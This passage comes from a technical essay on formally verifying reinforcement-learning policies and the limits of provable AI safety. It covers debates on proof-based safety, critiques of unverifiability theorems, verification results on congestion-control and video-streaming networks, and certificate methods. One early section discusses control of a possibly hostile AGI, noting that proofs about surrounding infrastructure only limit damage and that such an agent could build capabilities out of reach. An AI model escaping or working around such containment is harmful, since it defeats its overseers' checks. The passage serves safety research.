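Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but drew different conclusions. His main reply was that engineers can design systems with proof in mind, so they do not have to verify whatever system they happen to have. He argued that a competent programmer already has an informal argument for why a program is correct, and that a formal version is typically only four to ten times as long. This is a good reply for ordinary software, but it does not carry over directly to a trained network, because no programmer chose the weights for a reason that someone could write out.

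He also disputed that science lacks complete rules, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. A critic answered that nobody can calculate what those theories predict for most everyday phenomena. Engineers use separate approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and choose them by experiment. A third participant defended Carroll's claim, arguing that a computer of unlimited power could derive the freezing point of water from known physics. But complete laws help a verifier only if someone can compute with them, and this participant probably agreed with the critic about formal verification.

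Omohundro's better evidence was the world's five million bridges, many of which have stood for centuries. He argued that engineers know the range in which their models hold, so their confidence amounts to more than a rough approximation over a short period. They could write their design rules in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, and software could check whether an AI's design follows them. The critic replied that those rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, but a designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit what the rules leave out. Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and argued that this calls for more formal modelling.

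He expected AI to do most of that work. Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs, but saw little sign that it would soon help with modelling and specification, on which human experts have spent millions of hours. The successes ARIA has since cited are in software, where the rules are exact, so they do not settle the disagreement about the physical world.

Later in the discussion, Omohundro described a narrower goal than critics had assumed. He wanted to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, using sound cryptography, software without security holes, and hardware that does not leak secrets. For DNA synthesis, he wanted machines that provably refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a body that has judged it safe. This does not require a proof that the sequence is harmless.

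This answers much of Dickson's argument from biology, because the theorem would cover only the signature check. Dickson's worry about matching proofs to machines remains. A buyer needs to know that their synthesiser is the one the proof describes, and checking may require taking it apart.

One participant had thought that Omohundro meant to prove an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, and welcomed the clarification. The participant still called the plan a partial solution, because a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure somewhere out of reach. Omohundro agreed that this problem was potentially huge. In this version of the plan, proofs would cover the locks, chips and programs around an agent. They could limit the damage it does, but would reveal little about how the agent itself behaves, which is what a multi-step proof about a policy is meant to show.

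### Specifying "causes no harm elsewhere"

Another participant, a supporter of programs that carry their own proofs, asked how anyone would write the specification. A program can come with a proof about its own behaviour, such as that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But suppose it must also never trigger a bug in a database server somewhere on the internet through a series of requests that each look innocent. Nobody may have discovered the bug yet, and the proof checker will not contain the code of every server the program might contact. Forbidding the program to affect anything would work but make it useless. The participant added that this was the easy case because software, unlike biology, follows exact rules.

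In a multi-step query, the difficulty appears in B, the predicate that marks the bad states. For the robot, B was d ≤ 0, and the model included d. No model of a coding agent that an engineer could write today would include a server on another continent. The query therefore has no variable for that server, and B cannot mark the server's failure as bad.

Omohundro told such critics that he had never claimed formal methods could find the rules for any property someone might want, only that if a system really guarantees a safety property, a formal proof of it exists. He cited Gödel's completeness theorem, but that theorem guarantees a proof only when a statement holds in every structure that satisfies the chosen axioms. A property can be true of one actual system and still not follow from the axioms an engineer wrote down. Someone also has to state the property first, which was what the participant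 had asked about.

Omohundro also argued that developers should not expose the public to a system if they cannot put provable bounds on its safety. This policy is coherent, but it would effectively ban today's language-model agents.

Human behavior is as hard to specify as the behavior of distant servers. The commenter who asked about economic value also asked how to build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or how to specify that an AI will not exploit that psychology. A model that assumes people might do anything would be sound but useless, as in the emergency-braking example. A tighter model would need limits on how a person can respond to persuasion, and there is no established theory from which to derive those limits.

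Another comment on that post dismissed the idea of approximations that are both sound and informative, and added that nobody who believed in a guarantee would need to monitor a system while it runs. The second point is mistaken, because a monitor can report when one of the guarantee's assumptions fails.

### Claims that verification is impossible

A mathematical proof that advanced AI cannot be verified would make arguments about bridges or biology unnecessary. Jilk's paper contains an early theorem of this kind, and two single-author preprints from 2026 make broader claims. A preprint carries little authority of its own, so the strength of each depends on its assumptions and whether its conclusion follows from them.

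Jilk relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns properties of what a program computes rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Jilk applies this to policies, where a policy is any computable rule that maps a history of observations and actions to the next action. If the standard of behaviour forbids some histories and always leaves the agent an acceptable action, no algorithm can decide for every such policy whether it always meets the standard. Jilk says that a person might still prove that a particular agent always does. He argues against certainty about general AI, and accepts that verification may be useful in narrow domains.

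In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) assumes a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite its own code without restriction. He applies Rice's theorem to such systems when their inputs are unlimited. For finite ones, he uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in all finite structures. He uses it to reply to Melo and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that restricting AI to machines that always halt would make alignment decidable.

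A fixed policy with a bounded horizon meets none of these assumptions. A query about any finite ReLU network with linear constraints and a fixed k, like the robot's query, has finitely many combinations of neuron modes. A standard procedure can check each in finite time. Gumbau Mezquita himself states that safety is decidable for any one fixed finite structure.

For fixed structures, he describes the barrier as the amount of computation required. He argues that the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Assuming that some of those problems have no efficient solution, he infers that no method faster than exponential exists. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods. PSPACE-hardness also describes how the required computation grows across a family of problems, so it does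 not show that any particular policy is too hard to check.

He then turns to systems that change and proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will stay the same. He concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after the change. His own example contradicts this conclusion. A program in the example counts as safe if it gives an answer on every input, and the modification removes its answers on every input except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. The conclusion holds for some other modifications, but not for all those the theorem covers.

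Another of his theorems concerns checkers that judge a system by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs. For any such checker that accepts faultless evidence, he constructs a changing system that passes at every stage but misbehaves on inputs outside the set. This is a sound argument against relying on tests. He extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier can reason about the weights without inspecting inputs one by one, as in the first robot query.

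Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, takes a different route. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x. Here x encodes one input, the AI's output and the policy it should obey, and P(x) means that the output complies. Hasan assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, compliant strings make up at least some fixed fraction of all strings, which guarantees that some are very complex. The theorem is that a sound formal system whose proofs a computer can list cannot, for large enough n, prove any statement of the form

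P(x) ∧ K(x) > n

If it could, a short program could search the proofs for such a statement and print its x. The program's length would be a constant plus roughly log n bits, which is less than n when n is large. So x would have a description shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n.

The proof is correct, but it depends entirely on the difficulty of proving the second half of the statement, K(x) > n. Chaitin showed in 1974 that such systems cannot prove this for any x once n passes some threshold. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all complex compliant cases, although the paper defines certification as proving P(x) alone. Suppose x records a robot's distance, written to a million random digits, and its next move, and the policy requires the move to be shorter than the distance. Comparing the two numbers proves compliance, however complex the digits are. Hasan's proposed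 remedy, attaching a proof to each case, also works only if P(x) has a proof. The theorem therefore sets no limit on proving that a policy complies, whatever the size of the network.

These results matter more for systems that run without limit. Rice's theorem applies to an agent that may write and run any program for any length of time. Even then, the theorem only rules out a method that works for all agents, so a proof may still be possible for an agent that engineers designed to be verified.

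A query about a language-model agent is also decidable if the weights are fixed, the input length and number of steps are limited, and the environment model is finite, because a computer could in principle try every case. In practice there are far too many cases to try. If the model reads 1,000 tokens, or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs to its first decision alone.

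## The view that they mainly expose faulty specifications and rewards

A verifier can be useful even if it never produces a guarantee. To use one, an engineer must write down exactly what the policy must not do, and if the policy does it anyway, the engineer gets a concrete run to replay. On the most modest view of the research on small policies, these are its main benefits, and neither requires a long horizon or a large network.

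The early tools fit this view well. Amir and colleagues write that the first version of whiRL found violations but could not prove properties of practical significance without very strong assumptions. Eliyahu and colleagues, who built that version, suggest that developers can take a counterexample as a sign that the policy needs more training or more data, add it to the training data, or write a rule by hand that overrides the network in such situations. All of these are ways to fix the policy, but more training will not help if the fault lies in the reward or in the property itself.

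### Wrong formula, wrong reward or failed training

Suppose an engineer wants the robot never to touch the wall, but types d ≤ 1 for the bad states instead of d ≤ 0, where d is the robot's distance from the wall in metres. The verifier reports a violation after three steps, when the worst run leaves the robot 0.95 metres from the wall. Anyone who replays this run will see that the robot did nothing wrong and that the error is in the formula.

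The retrained robot, which moves by v = 0.5d, really does hit the wall at step four of its worst run, so here the formula is right. The reward may be to blame. Suppose training gave the robot one point per metre moved forward and subtracted a penalty c for hitting the wall, which ends the run. Starting from 2 metres with the full drift, the retrained robot earns

1 + 0.45 + 0.175 + 0.0375 − c ≈ 1.66 − c

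The original robot, facing the same drift, moves forward 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 metres and then stops, for a total reward of 0.75. If c is 0.5, crashing gives a higher reward, 1.16. The designer then has to change the reward, because a more successful learner would crash more reliably.

If c is 5, crashing earns −3.34, so the careful policy now scores higher. Training did not find it, perhaps because few training runs had so much drift. Training maximises the average score over all its situations, so a full comparison would cover each policy's scores in all of them, not just in one run.

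To find the cause of a counterexample, a person has to judge whether the run is really bad and work out whether a better-behaved policy would have earned more reward.

A wrong formula can also make a property too easy to satisfy. If the engineer types d ≤ −1 for the bad states, the four-step query on the retrained robot is UNSAT, although the robot hits the wall. The solver then returns no run to replay, and nothing prompts the engineer to recheck the formula.

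### Ten requirements for three systems

In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues used a tool called whiRL to check ten requirements on three published systems and found violations of six. The systems were Aurora, which sets the rate at which a computer sends internet traffic; Pensieve, which picks the resolution of each four-second chunk of a streamed video; and DeepRM, which assigns processors and memory to queued jobs.

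| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, do not keep the same rate forever | No violation found |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually raise the rate | Violation |
| Aurora | Under heavy packet loss, lower the rate at once | Violation |
| Aurora | Under persistent heavy packet loss, eventually lower the rate | No violation found |
| Pensieve | If chunks keep arriving quickly, eventually leave the lowest resolution | Violation |
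| Pensieve | If chunks keep arriving slowly, eventually stop picking higher resolutions | No violation found |
| DeepRM | With half the resources free and five small jobs queued, do not wait | Proof |
| DeepRM | With all resources free and one large job queued, do not wait | Violation |
| DeepRM | With no resources free and five small jobs queued, wait | Violation |
| DeepRM | With no resources free and five large jobs queued, wait | Violation |

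"No violation found" applies only up to the horizon checked, at most ten decisions. The DeepRM rows use the paper's numbering, which does not quite match its description of the results.

Aurora's network receives recent measurements of delay and the sending ratio (packets sent divided by packets that arrive). In the counterexample for excellent conditions, no packets are lost and delay is close to its minimum, yet the network keeps lowering the rate until it reaches the lowest possible value and stays there. In the counterexample for heavy loss, at least half the packets are lost in every recorded interval, and the network leaves the rate unchanged. Both runs look like real faults, since a congestion controller is supposed to use spare capacity and slow down when packets are lost.

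The first of these runs also casts doubt on a requirement that Aurora passed. Eliyahu and colleagues wanted Aurora not to get stuck at its current rate, and they wrote this as a ban on the network outputting zero forever. A network that keeps outputting decreases satisfies this formula, but it still gets stuck once the rate reaches its minimum.

For Pensieve, the tool found a counterexample at every video length it tried, from 12 to 36 seconds. In each one, every chunk after the first arrives at the lowest resolution, even though chunks download faster than they play. The first chunk is assumed to be already downloaded.

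Amir and colleagues proved that when DeepRM's queue holds five identical jobs, the network always gives a higher probability to starting the second job than to waiting, whatever the level of resource use. Waiting is therefore never its first choice, even when the cluster is full. This means the counterexamples with no free resources were typical behaviour rather than rare exceptions.

The result also explains why DeepRM does not wait when resources are free and small jobs fill the queue. The network passes that test because it never waits when small jobs fill the queue, whether or not resources are free, much as the stationary robot without drift passes the collision test. The result doesn't explain the failure with one large job, because the queue is not full in that case.

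Amir and colleagues attribute the preference for the second job to a suboptimal policy, which would be a training failure. But the formula could also be at fault. If the surrounding program ignores an order to start a job that does not fit and moves on to the next time step, then picking the second job on a full cluster has the same effect as waiting. Eliyahu and colleagues warn that some of the systems they studied include checks that override the network, and that their negative results should be read with this in mind. Neither paper compares the rewards of the two choices.

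Writing the requirements down also meant making decisions, such as defining "excellent conditions" partly as a delay within 1% of the lowest observed so far. Eliyahu and colleagues call such constants "fairly ad hoc" and suggest searching for the range of inputs on which a requirement holds.

Amir and colleagues built a search of this kind. For heavy loss, the user sets an upper limit on the sending ratio, and the tool uses binary search to find the lowest lower limit at which the network always reduces its rate. In some of the copies of Aurora they trained, failures occurred only when the largest recent sending ratio was at least twice the smallest. Yang and colleagues later found a similar boundary. With the ratio capped at 100, their network reliably lowered its rate only if no recent ratio was below about 50, again a factor of two. A designer can learn more from these boundaries than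 from a single bad run, because they suggest that fluctuating loss, rather than heavy loss itself, causes the failures.

### The reward explanation

Pensieve's reward includes a large penalty for rebuffering, which happens when playback stops because the next chunk has not arrived. A policy that stays at the lowest resolution will seldom incur this penalty. Eliyahu and colleagues speculate that this is why Pensieve met the requirement for slow connections but failed the one for fast connections. They suggest that a stronger incentive to use available bandwidth might produce better results, but they did not retrain Pensieve with a different reward.

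The explanation is plausible, but the counterexample alone cannot confirm it. Chunks keep arriving quickly in that run, so a higher resolution would presumably have earned more reward. But the policy has to pick a resolution before it is clear whether the connection will stay fast. If fast spells in training often ended suddenly, staying at a low resolution may have earned more on average because of the large penalty, and the designer should change the reward. If they rarely did, a better policy was available and training failed to find it. Retraining with a smaller penalty and everything else unchanged would help separate these possibilities.

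Eliyahu and colleagues collected some evidence about training time. They propose verification as an acceptance test, in which developers list the properties a network must have and run the verifier during training to see when it has them all. They tried this on Aurora over seven training episodes. The two requirements that the final network met already held after the first episode, and the two that it failed never held. For Pensieve, over ten episodes, the requirement that the final network met also held from very early on.

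They hypothesise that both rewards punish a few outcomes so heavily that the network quickly learns to avoid them but fails to learn other things, even over long periods. The results make it less likely that the networks just needed a little more time, but don't distinguish a bad reward from bad training data. Aurora learned in an emulator, and if long spells of excellent conditions were rare there, the network might have failed to learn even with a good reward. An acceptance test can show developers that a network isn't ready, but they still have to work out what to change.

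### Changing the reward or repairing the policy

Yang and colleagues tested changing the reward in response to failed verification, although on other systems. Their tool trains a network for a while and then verifies it. If a property fails, the tool measures how far the property would have to be relaxed for the network to satisfy it. For example, if the output should be above 0 for every positive input but is guaranteed only to be above −5, the gap is 5.

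The next round of training subtracts a penalty for each violation. The penalty is larger when the state is deep inside the region where the property applies, and it can also depend on the gap. For properties that span several steps, the tool passes part of the penalty back to earlier actions. Training ends once performance has settled and every property has a proof.

They tried this on six standard control tasks, which did not include congestion control or video streaming. Ordinary training produced networks that violated the chosen property on three of the tasks. The new method produced networks that were proven to satisfy it on all six, with average scores equal to or slightly above those from ordinary training. So changes guided by verification can remove a violation without an obvious loss in performance, at least on small benchmarks. This makes the proposal for Pensieve more credible,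 though the proposal itself was not tested.

One of the six tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart, shows how hard it can be to tell a reward fault from a training fault. The property required the network to push right if the cart was near the left edge and moving right, with the pole leaning far to the right. The ordinary network scored 500 in every one of 100 test episodes, as the new one did, but still violated the property. A penalty for violations would not have helped by itself, because ordinary training recorded no violations to penalise. The network could learn to avoid the fault only if someone supplied the missing situations, so in such cases the tool also generates counterexamples and adds them to the training data.

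Retraining can change the policy everywhere and so introduce new failures. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, therefore change only the parts of a policy that cause trouble. Those parts are hard to find because the decisive mistake may come several steps before the violation. When the robot with v = 0.5d is 0.075 metres from the wall, a drift of 0.1 metres will carry it into the wall even if it stands still. One step earlier, at 0.35 metres, standing still would leave it at 0.25 metres, and its usual rule would then leave it 0.025 metres from the wall at step four.

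Their method automates this reasoning for controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. Software computes an over-approximation of the states the controller can reach. When it finds a possible violation, it looks for a safe alternative action. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that stays safe for one step longer. Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for a single assignment that repairs them all and stays close to the original. Verification then resumes from the earliest step the changes affect.

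The method repaired all five controllers that Kresse and colleagues had trained to keep a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, and it certified them as safe for runs of any length. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. By the comparison used for the robot, this suggests that training had failed, because a safer policy with a higher reward was available. The researchers also trained conventional neural controllers for the same task for another 200,000 steps with a tool called STLGym. None of these reached 100% safety in tests, and some lost much of their reward.

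A repair like this does not require anyone to diagnose the fault first, which is convenient but can leave a bad reward in place for the next round of training. It also makes the formula more important, because the software will alter the policy to satisfy whatever formula it receives.

### Conflicting verdicts

The whiRL papers show how easily a formula, or a description of one, can go wrong. Eliyahu and colleagues report that, for k = 2, Aurora violates the requirement to eventually raise its rate in excellent conditions. Amir and colleagues report a proof, also for k = 2, that Aurora satisfies this requirement on every infinite run, and they say they use it "as formulated in" the earlier paper.

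Let G(x) mean that x is a good state, one that meets the requirement. Eliyahu and colleagues were looking for a loop without good states, which for k = 2 means a solution to

I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ ¬G(x₂) ∧ x₂ = x₁

Amir and colleagues were looking for any two consecutive states that are not good, from any starting point:

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ ¬G(x₂)

Every solution to the first query also solves the second. If the network, T and G are the same in both, the first cannot be SAT while the second is UNSAT.

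The surrounding text does not resolve the conflict. Amir and colleagues write that the earlier tool could not verify the requirement, but mention no counterexample to it. They do write that the earlier work found a violation of a stricter requirement, that Aurora should never lower its rate at the next step in excellent conditions. Eliyahu and colleagues do not list that requirement separately, though their counterexample to the eventual increase contains such decreases. The formal definition in the later paper has the same structure as the earlier one, but with ε in place of 0.01. Slides from an October 2021 talk by Amir and colleagues show k = 2 beside "eventual increase", which is consistent with either verdict.

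Yang and colleagues rechecked all four Aurora requirements with their own tool. They agreed with Eliyahu and colleagues on three, including that Aurora violates the eventual-increase requirement. They disagreed on the fourth, which requires Aurora to eventually lower its rate under persistent heavy loss. Eliyahu and colleagues had found no violation up to the horizon they could check, and Amir and colleagues had reported a proof for all infinite runs, but Yang and colleagues found a violation. They write that the whiRL researchers confirmed a mistake after hearing from them, and attribute it to an incorrect encoding of the property.

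This is only one side's account of the exchange. If it is correct, it partly supports the view, since a formula was wrong. But the wrong formula produced an apparent proof, and other researchers found the error when they encoded the property again, not through a counterexample. The error would also undermine part of the acceptance test, because the eventual decrease was one of the two requirements that Aurora seemed to have learned after a single episode.

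The DeepRM results contain a smaller inconsistency. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the tool verified property 1, which concerns small jobs when resources are half free. They then describe the result as a proof that DeepRM will schedule a single large job when all resources are free, but that is property 2, which they have just listed as violated. Amir and colleagues summarise the earlier result as a proof about small jobs, but with all resources free instead of half. The total is six violations on either reading.

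The two papers give similar names to different formulas for Pensieve. Eliyahu and colleagues treated any resolution above the lowest as bad on a persistently slow connection. Amir and colleagues proved their version under stated assumptions about download times, but their formal definition rules out only the highest resolution, so a network that picks the second-highest could still satisfy it.

### Why the absence of faults matters

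Supporters of formal guarantees can agree that counterexamples are useful but object that debugging is not the main purpose of verification. The slides by Amir and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A designer who has fixed six faults still does not know whether a seventh exists. Eliyahu and colleagues make a related point about monitors that watch a running system and switch to a safe policy when its decisions become unreliable. A monitor reacts after trouble has begun, whereas verification can rule out a specified kind of trouble before deployment.

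Aurora shows that this argument needs a qualification. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by feeding its inputs to the network and checking the outputs, but an UNSAT result provides no inputs to run, so confidence in it depends on the formula, the environment model and the solver. It would be sensible for a second person to encode the property independently before anyone relies on the proof, since that is how the apparent error in the Aurora work was found.

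Even so, a proof can establish what debugging leaves uncertain. Kresse and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated car and ran it 1,000 times without seeing any unsafe behaviour. Verification still found a possible violation after three steps, so it did not certify the controller. The researchers changed the controller's actions in 39 cells, several of which the test runs almost never visited, and the new version passed verification.

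They do not know whether the original controller would ever have left the safe region. The suspicious cells may contain rare faults, or the over-approximation may include movements that the car can't make. The repair may not have fixed a real bug, but anyone deciding whether to use the controller now has a proof that covers every permitted starting state in the model, including the situations that 1,000 test runs almost never reached.

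## How far size and horizon limit the proofs

Kresse and colleagues could certify their car controller for runs of any length partly because it was a finite table of actions. Most DRL policies are neural networks, which are harder to analyse. The computation needed to prove something about a network depends on how many neurons the network has, how many decisions the run contains, and how many numbers describe a state.

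### The cost of another decision

Eliyahu and colleagues point out that a query about t decisions contains t copies of the network. For a network with n ReLU neurons, this raises the worst case from 2ⁿ combinations of modes to 2ᵗⁿ. Answering such queries is NP-complete, and no known method for any NP-complete problem avoids very steep growth in running time in the worst case.

Aurora, the congestion controller, has 48 ReLU neurons, each of which is either active or inactive. One decision therefore has up to 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, and each further decision multiplies that maximum by about 280 trillion.

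The measured times grew more slowly than the worst case, but still fast. For the requirement that Aurora eventually lower its rate under persistent heavy loss, the tool needed seconds for up to three decisions, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven or eight. For nine and ten, it had not finished after 24 hours. Between three and eight decisions, the running time rose by a factor in the thousands, while the worst case rose by a factor of about 10⁷². The solver evidently rules out most combinations many at a time. Even so, the running time grew roughly fivefold with each added decision. At that rate, a computer a thousand times faster would extend the horizon by only four or five decisions.

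Checking the same network against another requirement, that it not keep the same rate forever in excellent conditions, took only seconds, even though the tool searched up to ten decisions and found no counterexample. The input ranges probably explain why this check was so much easier. "Excellent conditions" fixes the sending ratio at exactly 1 and keeps the delay measurements within narrow bands, so most neurons can hardly change mode. "Heavy loss" allows any sending ratio from 2 upwards, so many more combinations are possible.

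Pensieve, the video streamer, has 384 neurons, eight times as many as Aurora, yet its queries covering eight decisions took only about an hour. Eliyahu and colleagues restricted those queries to runs that begin with a single downloaded chunk and an otherwise empty history. They also fixed one of two inputs that depend non-linearly on each other. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how long a query will take unless one also knows how much the query lets the inputs vary.

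Still, the gap between these policies and a language model is enormous. Amir and colleagues describe Aurora as a network with 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 48 neurons and one output. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, come to

30 × 48 + 48 + 48 × 1 + 1 = 1,537

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 114 million times as many. A language model also runs its network once for every token it writes, so a query of this kind would need 200 copies of the network to cover a single action consisting of a 200-token reply.

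Horizons are harder to compare than sizes because "horizon" has another use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes "time horizons" for language-model agents, which measure how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. An agent might take twenty actions or two thousand to finish a task that takes a person four hours, so a time horizon in hours does not correspond to any particular value of k.

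### Short queries about endless runs

A short query can sometimes prove a property of endless runs. Amir and colleagues applied k-induction to requirements that something good eventually happens. Their solver looks for k consecutive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good. If no such sequence exists, every stretch of k states contains a good state, however long the run goes on.

They reported three such proofs. One about Pensieve succeeded at k = 1 after about 20 minutes. The proof that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions succeeded at k = 2 within seconds, and the proof that it eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss succeeded at k = 5 after about four and a half hours. Other researchers' results contradict both Aurora proofs, in one case apparently because a property was encoded wrongly. The proofs are therefore weak evidence about Aurora, though their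 running times are still useful evidence of how much computation the method needs.

The induction proof for Pensieve covers only cases in which all eight chunks in the network's memory took the same time to download. Amir and colleagues tried every download time from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, fixing the video buffer at four seconds and letting the number of remaining chunks vary freely. The proof does not cover a connection that delivers one chunk in five seconds and the next in nine.

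Both versions of the tool save time by using the overlap between successive states. For example, Aurora's inputs are its last ten sets of three measurements. In a loop that repeats every two decisions, the history must alternate between two sets, so only six independent numbers determine all 30 inputs. To save more time, Eliyahu and colleagues recommend that designers leave out redundant inputs, such as Pensieve's throughput and download time, and choose activation functions that verifiers support.

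The price of k-induction is that the requirement must already follow from a few consecutive steps, whatever state the run is in. Take the robot without drift, and require it eventually to come within 1.5 metres of the wall. At each step, its distance beyond the 1-metre mark halves. If the state space stops at 4 metres, the slowest run is 4, 2.5, 1.75, 1.375, and the proof closes at k = 4. If the robot can start at any distance, it still reaches 1.5 metres in every run, but from a distance of

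1 + 0.5 × 2ᵐ

metres it needs m steps. Whatever k the engineer tries, some starting distance gives k bad states in a row, so the proof never closes.

If a controller needs twenty decisions to recover from a disturbance, a proof by this method needs a k of about twenty. In practice, the search can run out of time at smaller values, as it did at k = 9 for the heavy-loss requirement on Aurora.

### What no solver can decide

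A better solver would extend the horizon, but no solver can answer every question about runs of unlimited length. When the policy is a ReLU network and the environment model is piecewise linear, each step of the closed loop applies the same piecewise-linear map. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994) showed in *Computability with Low-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* that applying such a map repeatedly can simulate any computer program, even with two state variables.

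The idea is to treat a computer's memory as a long strip of digits. The digits to the left of the current position become the decimal places of one number, and those to the right become the decimal places of another. Moving along the strip means multiplying one number by a constant and dividing the other, and writing a digit means adding a constant. These operations are all linear, and the current digit and instruction determine which one applies. A region of the state space can then represent the program having stopped.

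An algorithm that could always tell whether a run ever enters a given region could therefore always tell whether a program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether a program stops, so unbounded reachability is undecidable for these systems.

This result does not affect most practical work. For any fixed k the question remains decidable, and a particular policy may have an easy proof for endless runs, as the robot without drift did. The imitation also needs numbers of unlimited precision. A real computer has finitely many states, but that does not help much, because Aurora's 30 inputs at 32 bits each would allow 2⁹⁶⁰ states. The result does mean that an engineer who keeps raising k has no general way to know whether the next value will succeed or whether none ever will.

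### Certificates in place of longer runs

K-induction fails for the robot that can start at any distance, but a certificate easily covers this case because the Lyapunov function V = d − 1 halves at every step from any starting distance beyond 1 metre.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to turn this idea into a query. Let g(x) be the state that follows x under the policy, and let B be a box-shaped region around the target state. The engineer proposes a function V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and chooses a level ρ. The verifier then has to show that every x in B with V(x) below ρ satisfies

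V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)  and  g(x) ∈ B

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. A run that starts in B below the level ρ can then never leave that region, because each step keeps it inside the box and V cannot rise. After t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so with κ = 0.1 it falls below 1% of that value within 44 steps. The query contains one copy of the policy and two of V, and neither number depends on the length of the run.

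A barrier function h concerns only safety. It is zero or positive on the safe states and negative outside them. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall, and this limit shrinks to zero as h does, so a run that starts safe cannot leave the safe states.

Certificates can also allow for disturbances. Suppose each disturbance adds at most ν to V after the usual fall. Li and colleagues show that V still stays below ρ throughout the run if ν/κ is no larger than ρ. For the robot that can reverse, V can be its distance from the 1-metre mark. Then κ is 0.5 and ν is the drift of 0.1 metres, so ν/κ is 0.2 metres, which is exactly how far inside the mark the drift can hold the robot.

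The clearest application to deep reinforcement learning is a simulated spacecraft that has to dock without breaking safety limits. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to serve as certificates for a learned docking policy, then checked them with a network verifier. Such a certificate assigns a value to each state. Every unsafe state must have a higher value than any permitted start, and every step before docking must lower the value by at least some amount ε. The spacecraft then cannot enter an unsafe state or fly forever without docking. If the value starts at 10, can never go below 0, and falls by at least 0.01 per step, docking takes at most 1,000 steps, even though the verifier checks only a single step.

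A single certificate for the whole region was hard to train and verify, so Mandal and colleagues used a sequence of them. Each certificate guarantees that the spacecraft reaches the region where the next one applies. This is a convincing answer to the problem of long horizons, at least for a system with simple, well-understood physics.

The hard part is then finding the certificate V. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) observe in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that certificates are often hard to compute. If the check fails, the policy may be unsafe, or the engineer may have chosen a poor V. Some groups therefore train the policy and the certificate together, so that training favours networks the verifier can handle. Li and colleagues also describe this approach.

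### Bounds instead of cases

α,β-CROWN, the verifier in Li and colleagues' tutorial, does not begin by listing neuron modes. It encloses each neuron between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output is never above the line

u(z − l)/(u − l)

For the robot, z = 0.5d − 0.5. When d ranges from 0 to 4 metres, z ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and the line simplifies to 0.375d. A single command therefore never moves the robot more than 37.5% of its distance to the wall, so this one calculation proves that no single command carries it into the wall.

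The bound is loose, since at 1 metre it allows a move of 0.375 metres although the real robot stands still. If a loose bound fails to settle a query, the verifier splits the input range in two and tries again on each part. Splitting at 1 metre makes the bound exact, because the neuron is then off throughout one part and on throughout the other. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these parts at once. Li and colleagues say that older solvers, by contrast, usually scale poorly because they make little use of parallel hardware.

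The computation needed to cut up the input range also grows exponentially, in this case with the number of state variables. Ten slices along each variable make 10,000 boxes for four variables, a million for six, and 10³⁰ for Aurora's 30 inputs. The verifier cuts only where necessary, so real counts can be far lower, but a wide range in many dimensions takes a lot of computation even for a small network.

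A very large network can be manageable to verify if the range of inputs is narrow. In 2022, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, introduced a benchmark based on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 90,000 times as many as Aurora. Each query concerns a single decision, with no closed loop, and the inputs stay close to a known image, though the changes can affect anything from one pixel to the whole picture. A large parameter count in a competition report is therefore weak evidence of how well multi-step proofs scale.

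### Closed loops in 2026

Akinwande and colleagues provide recent figures for closed loops. They took three systems from the benchmarks of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verifying control systems, and trained a small, a medium and a large neural controller for each. The controllers learned by imitating a conventional controller instead of by reinforcement, but this does not affect the verification. The table lists their results alongside those for the two earlier systems. Where a cell has three values, they refer to the small, medium and large controllers.

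| System | Inputs or state variables | Hidden neurons | Decisions covered | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, heavy loss | 30 | 48 | 8 | Hours |
| Pensieve | 25 | 384 | 8 | About 1 hour |
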